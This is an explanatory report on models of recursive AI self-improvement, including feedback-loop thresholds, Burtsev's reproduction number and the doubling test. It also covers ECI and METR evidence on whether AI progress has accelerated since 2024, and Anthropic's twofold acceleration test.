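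The scale problem from the previous section is less serious here. If we switched to a capability scale on which every percentage gain was twice as large, the elasticity of capability to algorithms would double and the elasticity of discovery to capability would halve, so their product would stay the same. But the condition only concerns whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Capability might not keep up, for example if it were close to a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that help with algorithm research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to work.

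An appendix to the paper adds another path, through methods that reduce the compute needed to run trained models. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, who can improve both the running methods and the training methods. Because each kind of method helps improve the other, we can't simply add the strengths of the paths. If each kind's own feedback is below 1, the two together accelerate when the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of their shortfalls from 1. Suppose the feedback within training methods has a strength of 0.8 and the feedback within running methods 0.7, and a 1% gain in either speeds up research on the other by 0.3%. The shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.3, with a product of 0.06. The cross-effects are both 0.3, with a product of 0.09, so the two together accelerate, although neither would do so alone.

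These elasticities may change over time. The loop strength could rise above 1 for a while and then fall back, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

### The doubling test

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain the threshold without elasticities. Imagine a system in which 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output becomes new input. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once input has doubled to 400, growing by 1% takes 4 new units, which requires an output of 40. If output has reached only 30, the growth rate falls to 0.75%. If it has reached 50, the growth rate rises to 1.25%. A feedback loop therefore accelerates only if output more than doubles when accumulated input doubles.

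They illustrate this with the human population. More people could farm more land and find better ways to farm it. The population doubled from about 200 million to 400 million in 1,100 years, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth accelerated through its own output, but the first doubling shows that such growth can still be slow. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

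Much of the AI literature also uses r for the number of times output doubles for each doubling of accumulated input. This doubling ratio is a different quantity from the exponent r in the growth equation and from the loop strength. All three pass 1 at the same point but can differ elsewhere. In Jones's model, if AI does all the research, research effort rises in proportion to A, and no effort is duplicated, a β of 0.5 gives a doubling ratio (the published r) of 2 and a loop strength of 1.5.

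### A fast process that fades and a slow one that builds

When staff, compute and loop strength are constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(loop strength − 1). We can use this to compare two imaginary processes that both start with A at 1. The first has a loop strength of 0.6 and a starting growth rate of 1.1 a year, so A is initially tripling every year. The second has a loop strength of 1.2 and a starting growth rate of 0.1 a year, or slightly over 10%.

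| | Strength 0.6: time taken | Growth rate afterwards | Strength 1.2: time taken | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold gain | 3.4 years | 0.44 | 18 years | 0.16 |
| Second tenfold gain | 8.6 years | 0.17 | 12 years | 0.25 |
| Third tenfold gain | 22 years | 0.07 | 7 years | 0.40 |

In the first few years, the first process is already slowing down and the second is speeding up, but anyone watching would pick the first as the more likely intelligence explosion because it is still growing faster. The second process's growth rate overtakes the first's after about 15 years, when the first has improved about 160-fold and the second only sixfold. The second's total improvement doesn't pass the first's until year 39. If its loop strength never changed, the second process would reach a mathematical singularity at year 50.

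The first process also won't necessarily appear to slow down. Suppose the company behind it increases its research effort every year, and extra effort speeds up discovery in proportion. An increase of about 55% a year is enough to keep A tripling annually. If the company doubles its effort every year, A's growth rises from threefold a year towards nearly sixfold. A chart would show acceleration, and AI would be contributing to it. But the loop strength would still be 0.6, and progress would begin to slow once the company stopped increasing its effort.

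### When AI pays for its own compute

The analysis so far has assumed that compute is fixed. In practice, a more capable model can bring in more revenue, which its developer can spend on chips to train a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It works for a whole economy, where AI raises output and part of that output goes into data centres, and for a single company, which can buy more chips without much affecting their price. They consider it self-evident that the company-level loop is already happening.

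Economic loops can make up for a core loop that is too weak. Take the earlier example with a loop strength of 0.9, and suppose that:

- 1% more capability brings in 0.2% more revenue, and purchases of compute rise in proportion;
- 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.8%, as much as 1% more algorithmic efficiency does;
- 1% more compute for experiments and AI researchers speeds up discovery by 0.25%.

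In Cunningham and colleagues' formula for this case, the threshold is 1 and the strength of the core loop is divided by β. The core loop therefore contributes 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Training compute adds 0.16 and research compute 0.08, for a total of 1.04. The process accelerates if its own revenue buys more compute, but it slows down if compute is fixed, because the core loop alone is below the threshold.

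In one economic loop, capable models earn money that buys compute to train more capable models. This loop doesn't involve better algorithms, and if it were strong enough, it could sustain an acceleration by itself.

Whether compute counts as an outside input depends on who pays for it and why. Compute that AI revenue pays for is part of the feedback. But Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the laboratories' spending is financed by investors' expectations rather than current revenue. They suggest treating the loop as running from capability to the whole budget, including the money a company can raise because its models improved. That is reasonable if the improvements are the cause. Money that investors would have put in anyway is an outside input, and the growth it buys is not evidence of the loop's strength.

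*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological and economic feedback in one general model, in which research in each sector raises the productivity of research in others. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result depends on the model and those settings, and full automation of software research is a very large assumption. Under that assumption, though, a small amount of automation in other sectors is enough to produce a singularity in the model.

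Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the core loop. A new algorithm can spread by copying, but a chip factory takes years to build.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Suppose an AI laboratory makes a small gain that puts it slightly ahead of its expected path. The lead could grow from one development cycle to the next, or it could shrink. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, tells the two cases apart with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of new infections that each infection causes in an epidemic:

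reproduction number = gain × share ÷ hardening

The gain is how much an increase in AI capability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing were lost in between. The share, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the fraction of that gain that reaches successor systems after testing, training and deployment. Hardening is the rate at which research gets less productive as capability rises.

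Suppose 1% more capability could make later research 0.6% more productive, and half of this gain reaches the successor. If research also gets 0.2% harder, the reproduction number is 0.3 divided by 0.2, or 1.5, and the lead grows. If research gets 0.4% harder, the number is 0.75 and the lead shrinks. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold. His hardening term corresponds to Jones's β, and his gain times share, 0.3 here, corresponds to the core loop. The loop strengths in the two examples would be 1.1 and 0.9.

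The share does not measure how autonomous the AI is. It can be high when people review and combine AI-generated results efficiently, and it can be low for a fully autonomous system if its results fail evaluation or never make it into the next model.

The baseline pace of research doesn't appear in the formula. A company that hires more people or buys more compute makes faster progress, but in Burtsev's basic model this also uses up the easy improvements faster, and the reproduction number stays the same.

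#### Four scenarios

To turn the formula into a timeline, Burtsev puts capability on a scale from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across important tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 2050, a date he chose to fit recent expert surveys. An improvement takes six months to affect later research, and the share rises from a half towards 1 as AI improves. Only the gain differs between the scenarios. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

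| Scenario | Gain | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev says he chose values to produce different kinds of behaviour, and that no direct estimates exist for the gain, the growth of the share or how research gets harder, so the results aren't forecasts. The baseline is also doubtful, because it uses dates from those expert surveys to represent a world without feedback, and the experts presumably expected AI to help with AI research.

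Feedback that is far too weak to sustain itself can still matter a great deal. With smooth scaling, the reproduction number never gets near 1, yet feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. The effects of feedback build up over time, so the scenarios differ much more in the time from AGI to ASI than in the time to AGI. A forecast of when ASI arrives could therefore be decades off even if the forecaster was only a few years wrong about AGI.

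#### The onset is hard to see

When the reproduction number passes 1, a lead that was shrinking very slowly starts to grow very slowly. Suppose research gets harder at a rate that would shrink a lead by about 20% a year without feedback, and each improvement takes six months to feed back. With a reproduction number of 1.1, the lead would grow by about 1.8% a year under Burtsev's approximation and take 38 years to double. That growth would be too slow to see on a capability chart. In the weak supercriticality scenario, the reproduction number is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, so this period begins and ends before AGI.

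Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the threshold has been passed.

#### Delay limits the speed

More staff and compute make an amplifying process faster, but only up to a limit. However large the research effort, a lead can at most be multiplied by the reproduction number once per delay, so its growth rate can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the lead can at most quadruple in a year. With a delay of one month, the limit would be about 4,000-fold a year. The delay is the generation time that Ord wants AI companies to report, and it determines how dangerous a given reproduction number would be.

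#### The runway is finite

In Burtsev's scenarios, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches the frontier of the paradigm. The hardening rate is 2 at the start, 4 at AGI and 10 at ASI. The reproduction number must eventually drop below 1 unless the gain also grows without limit. In the transient takeoff, it drops below 1 about two-thirds of the way to the frontier, after AGI but before ASI. In the rapid transition, it stays above 1 until after ASI, which is why that scenario goes from AGI to ASI in under six months.

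Burtsev assumes that a frontier exists, and the acceleration ends because of that assumption, so its ending isn't independent evidence that a real acceleration would end. Burtsev also allows for the frontier to move. A new architecture or theory could make room for more improvement, and AI progress might then come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

Hardware can hold back progress without changing the reproduction number. Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows by about 28% a year. If eight times the compute AGI needs is available when the software is ready, hardware never causes a delay. With twice the compute AGI needs, hardware delays only ASI, and with three-quarters of it, hardware delays both AGI and ASI. He notes that compute could also affect the feedback itself, for example by shortening development cycles,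 but these scenarios leave that out.

#### Laboratories can pass the threshold together

Burtsev extends the model to several research groups because AI laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, a lead in either would die out in isolation. But if each also passes on 0.4 of its gains to the other, a gain of one unit in both becomes 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1 units in both after a round, which puts the pair above the threshold even though each laboratory alone is below it.

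He compares three invented networks of research groups. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader has a reproduction number of exactly 1. In the second, an open ecosystem, all three groups have reproduction numbers below 1 but share a lot. In the third, competing blocs put in more effort but learn from each other slowly. The competing blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.75 for the open ecosystem and 10.4 for the closed laboratories. But the open ecosystem goes from AGI to ASI fastest, in 2.8 years, compared with about 4.5 for the blocs and just over 6 for the closed laboratories, even though its baseline research effort is a third lower than that of the blocs. The parameters are again illustrative, and other values could change the ranking. It would still be possible for a company to measure its own feedback accurately, find it too weak to sustain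 acceleration, and be part of an industry that was accelerating.

### Was Good right to say "unquestionably"?

Good was certain that his ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. Such a machine could fully automate AI research, but on either model, full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

Fully automating AI research would not necessarily cause an explosion. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the amount of research it does rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. In Jones's model, the loop strength is then 1 − β + λ, or 0.7 if β is 0.8 and λ is 0.5. If automation immediately multiplied research effort by ten, efficiency would at first grow about three times as fast as before. Growth would then slow, returning to its pre-automation rate before efficiency had doubled six times.

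With a β of 0.2 and the same λ, the loop strength would be 1.3 and Good would be right. In the 2025 note with the doubling test, Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration after full automation, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They raise this to about 90% if AI and robots also design and manufacture the chips. These are rough personal judgements, but even these researchers, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, don't consider it certain.

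A defender of Good could object that these models count researchers when they should measure how clever the researchers are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. If greater intelligence can achieve things that more researchers can't, better AI might speed up research far more than a count of copies suggests. That would strengthen the core loop, perhaps enough to sustain acceleration, but someone would still have to show that its strength exceeded β.

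Tadepalli's own model shows why full automation isn't necessary. In it, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can perform a growing share of them but never all. A fixed human staff can then concentrate on the rest. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, 100 people who do a tenth of the work can support ten times as much research as 100 people who do everything. When their share falls to a twentieth, they can support twenty times as much.

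In the model, this feedback sustains acceleration if two things improve fast enough relative to the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink, because those tasks limit overall progress. AI also has to get more work out of each chip, because otherwise every newly automated task spreads the same compute more thinly. Fast improvement in one can't make up for slow improvement in the other. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so meeting both conditions might not be enough in practice. Burtsev likewise allows people to remain in the loop, as long as their part of the work doesn't stop too much of the gain from reaching the next system.

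But the acceleration in Tadepalli's model lasts only if automation keeps advancing. If people always had to do a twentieth of the work, and the tasks came in fixed proportions, the same staff could never do more than twenty times as much research with AI as without it. Once they reached that limit, growth would slow as improvements got harder to find.

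## Whether AI progress is speeding up, and what is driving it

The first check for self-accelerating progress is whether the growth rate is rising. If it is, the second check is whether something other than AI's contribution to its own development explains the rise, such as more spending on compute or a new training method.

Both checks need a measure that works over several years. Most single benchmarks don't, because models soon go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon stay useful for longer.

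### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives each model a single score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Averaging the raw results wouldn't work, because different models have been tested on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one can be a better result than 90% on an easy one. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same test.

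The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, is set at 130, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, is set at 150. All other scores are relative to these two.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of the same kind:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one two units above has an 88% chance. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

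A scale like this is logarithmic, so a straight line on it means exponential growth in the odds. Cunningham and colleagues similarly define capability as e to the power of a model's ECI score, so a steady gain in points per year means that capability grows at a steady percentage rate. A self-sustaining acceleration in capability would appear as larger and larger point gains each year.

### METR's time horizon

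In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR tried to make scores more meaningful in human terms by timing people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then giving the same tasks to AI models. The tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. If a model completes most ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and few of the eight-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is two hours. The two hours refers to how long people take, and the model may finish in minutes or take longer than a person would.

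METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires greater reliability. The current version uses over a hundred software tasks, so a two-hour horizon doesn't measure performance on two hours of legal work or nursing. METR warns that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

### The speed-up in 2024

The best score on the ECI began to rise faster in about 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet at 8 April 2024, and the record rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

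These estimates are imprecise because only 17 models set records in those four years. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the criterion. The researchers didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that steepens continuously, which a feedback loop might produce.

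Epoch AI made that comparison in the April 2026 report that contains the mathematics index. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code. To test each curve, Epoch AI fitted it to only the earlier data, predicted the next six months, and repeated this with progressively more data.

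On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The line for reasoning models starts higher than the other and rises two to three times as fast.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't focused on training models to work with only five attempts and no outside tools, as the benchmark requires. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other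 kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

In the comparison, a one-time change of speed predicted the data at least as well as continuous acceleration. The hyperbola, the curve with a singularity, was not the best predictor, but it isn't ruled out, because several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures.

#### A steady rate since then

More recent data make it more likely that the speed-up was a one-time change. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the ECI record has risen along a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. The line for non-reasoning models rises at 6 points a year.

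If we split the recent period in two, the record rose at practically the same rate in both parts. It rose by 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year. It then rose by 12.5 points from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167, which makes the rate since GPT-5 about 16 points a year. But that score is well within the 162 to 171 range that Epoch AI had projected for its release date. One model scoring slightly above the central projection of 165 isn't evidence of a new acceleration.

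#### METR's doubling times

METR's measure also shows faster growth in recent years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January with new tasks and new testing software, gives these figures:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
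|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The periods overlap and the most recent one is short, so the last row depends on a small number of models. Their horizons are also uncertain. The older version of the test gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. For GPT-5, the older version gave 137 minutes and the new one 214. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, as GPT-5's does. But the change in test version alone raised GPT-5's estimate by about as much as two months of progress would at the 89-day rate.

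In March 2026 METR also corrected its modelling, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January table gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, so the horizon doubled every 113 days. If the correction took the full 20% off the later model and nothing off the earlier one, the doubling time would be 130 days. That is still much faster than one doubling every seven months, but a good part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 would be gone. Anthropic's June figure of about four months is probably a better guide to the doubling time than 89 days.

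METR's test now has trouble measuring the best models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails them. When there are few such tasks, the result depends heavily on them and on the assumed shape of the curve. We therefore can't tell from METR's measurements whether progress sped up again during 2026, when AI did more AI research than ever before.

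### The same progress on different scales

The ECI has risen in a straight line for two years, while the time horizon has risen exponentially. Ord explains how both trends can describe the same progress, even though they seem to show different kinds of growth.

His example is chess, where strength is usually given as an Elo rating. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, so people say that chess AI improves linearly. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic number, which determines the odds that one player beats another. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, its odds of winning rise from 1 to 1.8, 3.2, 5.6 and 10 over four years. The odds grow exponentially even though the rating rises linearly.

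In this case, either both scales have a singularity or neither does, because a number can't go to infinity while its logarithm stays finite. But not all scales are related this way. Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. Ord points out that this can go to infinity while another measure of the same machine only reaches 100%.

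Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 4% of its steps, and its developers reduce this by one percentage point each year:

| Year | Steps without a mistake | Average number of steps between mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 25 |
| 1 | 97% | 33 |
| 2 | 98% | 50 |
| 3 | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 100% | Infinite |

The values in the middle column form a straight line, and those in the right-hand column form a hyperbola with a singularity in year four. In that year the system simply stops making mistakes. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, the physics term for an infinity that comes from how a thing is measured and not from the thing itself.

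METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures, so it could in principle become infinite. According to Ord, a system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples, learning on the job or coming up with original ideas, which the test doesn't cover. Other systems could also be far better at the same kind of work, for example by solving harder problems with much less compute. Ord adds that the time horizon measures duration rather than speed, so an infinite horizon wouldn't shorten the rounds of AI development.

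A shrinking doubling time on METR's chart is weak evidence of a singularity, because some of the shrinkage could come from the scale itself as models become more reliable. The 2024 speed-up is harder to explain this way, since it also appears on the ECI and the mathematics index. Progress did speed up in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics.

### Chips, staff and better methods

The second check is what caused the change. Cunningham and colleagues collected these estimates of the growth in chips, staff and methods:

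| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | About 3.3-fold |
| Training compute of notable models, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold |
| Total staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency, main training run only | About 3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all stages of development | 3.5-fold to 10-fold |

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary the most. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the ECI, estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. Researchers disagree partly because they count different things and partly because companies have published little about their models' training compute since 2024.

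Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public product. More chips therefore allow both bigger models and more experiments that lead to better methods.

#### A rough sum

We can check whether these inputs are large enough to explain the rise in the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points and multiplying it by ten adds about 15.

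If better methods have the same effect as more compute, we can multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get what researchers call effective compute. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold:

- Compute adds 6.5 × ln(4.5), or 9.8 points a year.
- Better methods add 6.5 × ln(3), or 7.1 points a year.

The total is about 17 points a year, close to the 14 to 16 in Epoch AI's data. By this estimate, ordinary growth in compute and in the quality of methods can explain the current pace without a feedback loop.

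But the sum doesn't fit the years before 2024, which makes it less convincing. Training compute had long been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the sum would give about 17 points a year for that period, but the ECI was rising by only about 8. If compute added 9.8 points a year then, the methods must have been getting worse, which is implausible.

One reason for the mismatch is that the models at the top of the ECI didn't follow the general trend in training compute. Epoch AI lists estimates for three of them, and the same slope of 6.5 lets us work out how much of the gain compute explains:

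| | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 2023 to June 2024 | June 2024 to August 2025 |
| Gain on the ECI | 4.2 points | 20 points |
| Growth in training compute | 1.3-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Points that compute explains | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Points left over | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| Growth in efficiency needed to explain the rest | 1.4-fold a year | 6.9-fold a year |

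On these figures, bigger training runs explain less than a third of the gain in the second period, and most of the speed-up came from something else. The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's training compute spans a factor of ten, and at the top of that range the 6.9 would fall to about 2.6. The slope is also uncertain because models with more compute tend to be newer and use better methods, so a line fitted across models could attribute to compute some of the gain that came from those methods.

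The original sum is therefore right partly by luck. It shows that outside inputs are large enough to produce progress at today's pace, but not what made progress faster in 2024.

### Reasoning models as the explanation

Reasoning models are the most obvious candidate for the cause of any speedup. Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" stands for several changes that happened within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. They also let models use much more compute when answering a question, and models began to write out their reasoning before answering. These changes can raise a model's scores without faster growth in training compute or staff.

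The date of the ECI's breakpoint is only weak evidence against this explanation. The best breakpoint is in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and even its 90% interval ends in August. But Epoch AI's two-line model in that analysis requires the lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. The later analysis allows for one by fitting separate lines, and in September 2024 the line for reasoning models is nearly 5 points above the other. If we extend both lines backwards, they cross in about February 2024, so a fit that forces them to meet will put the change too early.

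The timing also makes it unlikely that AI research by AI caused the 2024 speed-up. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run code by itself, came out in February 2025, after progress had sped up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates at that time of how much AI helped engineers were not conclusively above zero. AI has since taken on far more of the work, but the ECI has kept rising at about the same rate.

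This is fairly strong evidence that the speed-up so far isn't a self-sustaining acceleration. It isn't conclusive, because improvements could be getting harder to find, as they did with computer chips, while AI's help makes up the difference. In that case, people alone might have managed only 10 points a year by 2026, with AI supplying the rest, and the chart would look the same as it would for steady progress without AI.

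### What algorithmic progress can hide

Nobody measures algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually estimate how much capability should have risen because of extra training compute and call the rest of the gain algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the part of economic growth that more workers and machines don't explain.

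The leftover part includes everything that made models better apart from larger training runs, such as new ideas, better training data, and longer reasoning at the time of use. The rough sum above comes out the same whether people or AI systems found these improvements, so it can't show that AI contributed nothing, even if it matches the observed rate perfectly.

AI could also be contributing a lot to progress without the ECI clearly showing it. Suppose efficiency triples each year but would have grown only 2.5-fold without AI. AI then adds about 1.2 ECI points a year. If efficiency would have grown only 1.7-fold without AI, then AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and adds about 3.6 points a year. The 90% interval for the ECI's rate of increase after April 2024 spans 5 points a year, so either contribution would be hard to detect.

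A second problem with counting the leftover part as algorithmic progress is that the calculation treats a better method as helping by the same proportion at every scale. But in 2025 Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that methods have improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones.

To show why this matters, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. If T is 10 and A is 100, capability is 10 × 10, or 100. If AI researchers then make the algorithms ten times as good, capability is still 100, because better algorithms help only once there is enough compute to run them on. If the company doubles its compute instead, capability rises to 400.

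If the real world is at all like this, part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on growing compute and would stop without it. That would make a self-sustaining acceleration harder, since it has to continue with compute held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because their companies kept building larger models. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

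### Amodei's claim and Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has taken both sides of this question. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI building AI had made progress drastically faster, and he wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". But in a system card published that month (the report on tests and risks that a company releases with a new model), Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

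Anthropic has applied this test in its system cards since Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. To meet it, the pace of progress has to double, the faster pace has to last, and AI has to be the cause. The last requirement is reasonable. In 2024 the ECI's rate rose 1.85-fold, which would have nearly met a test based only on speed, but new training methods explain that rise better than research by AI does.

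A sustained doubling of the pace should be easy to detect. If the ECI began to rise by 28 points a year instead of 14, new records would be more than 5 points above the old trend in four to five months, outside the range Epoch AI expects. Nothing like that has appeared in the ECI so far. But the ECI covers the whole industry and includes only released models, so it could miss a recent change inside one company.

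Finding the cause is much harder. Anthropic would need to know how fast its researchers would have progressed without AI, and it has no control group for comparison. Staff can say where an important idea came from, but AI may have helped by running the experiments that led to it or by freeing up the time of the person who had it. Many small contributions like these could add up to a large effect, even if people wouldn't credit any single advance to AI. Anthropic is also judging its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the assessment without access to its research.

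Amodei's claim and the system card don't strictly contradict each other, because "drastically" could mean less than twofold. A 50% increase in the pace would give Anthropic three years of progress in two, which many people would call drastic. Even a large effect on individual engineers may not double the pace. The staff that Anthropic surveyed for the Mythos Preview card reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. If staff account for a third of research spending, and we use that share as the elasticity of research effort with respect to their work, a fourfold gain would raise total research effort to only about 1.6 times its previous level.

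The system card is the better evidence because it commits Anthropic to a threshold that later results could contradict. But the threshold concerns how much AI adds at a given time, not how fast that contribution grows as models improve. A lasting one-off doubling would meet the threshold without any self-sustaining acceleration. AI could also be adding only 30% today and still be part of a self-sustaining loop, if each new model raised that figure by enough.

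## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Capability scores reflect everything that makes models better, so we can't use them to work out how much of the improvement came from AI's own work. For that we need evidence about the research itself: company records, staff estimates, experiments with developers, and tests in which AI agents (models that run code and use other tools over many steps) do research themselves.

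An ideal experiment would give two laboratories identical staff and chips, let only one use AI, and compare the models they built. Nobody has run this experiment, so every available measure uses something easier to observe. Counts of code are the easiest to collect, but they are also the furthest from the ideal comparison.

### Shares of the work

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The company counts only lines that reached production and were recorded as Claude's, so the true share may be higher. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given the same figure for his company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*.

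We can't infer how much AI speeds up research from the share of code it writes. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into instructions for the processor, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, including when AI research was slow. To measure the speedup, we would need to know how long people would have taken to write the code Claude wrote, and whether they would have written it at all.

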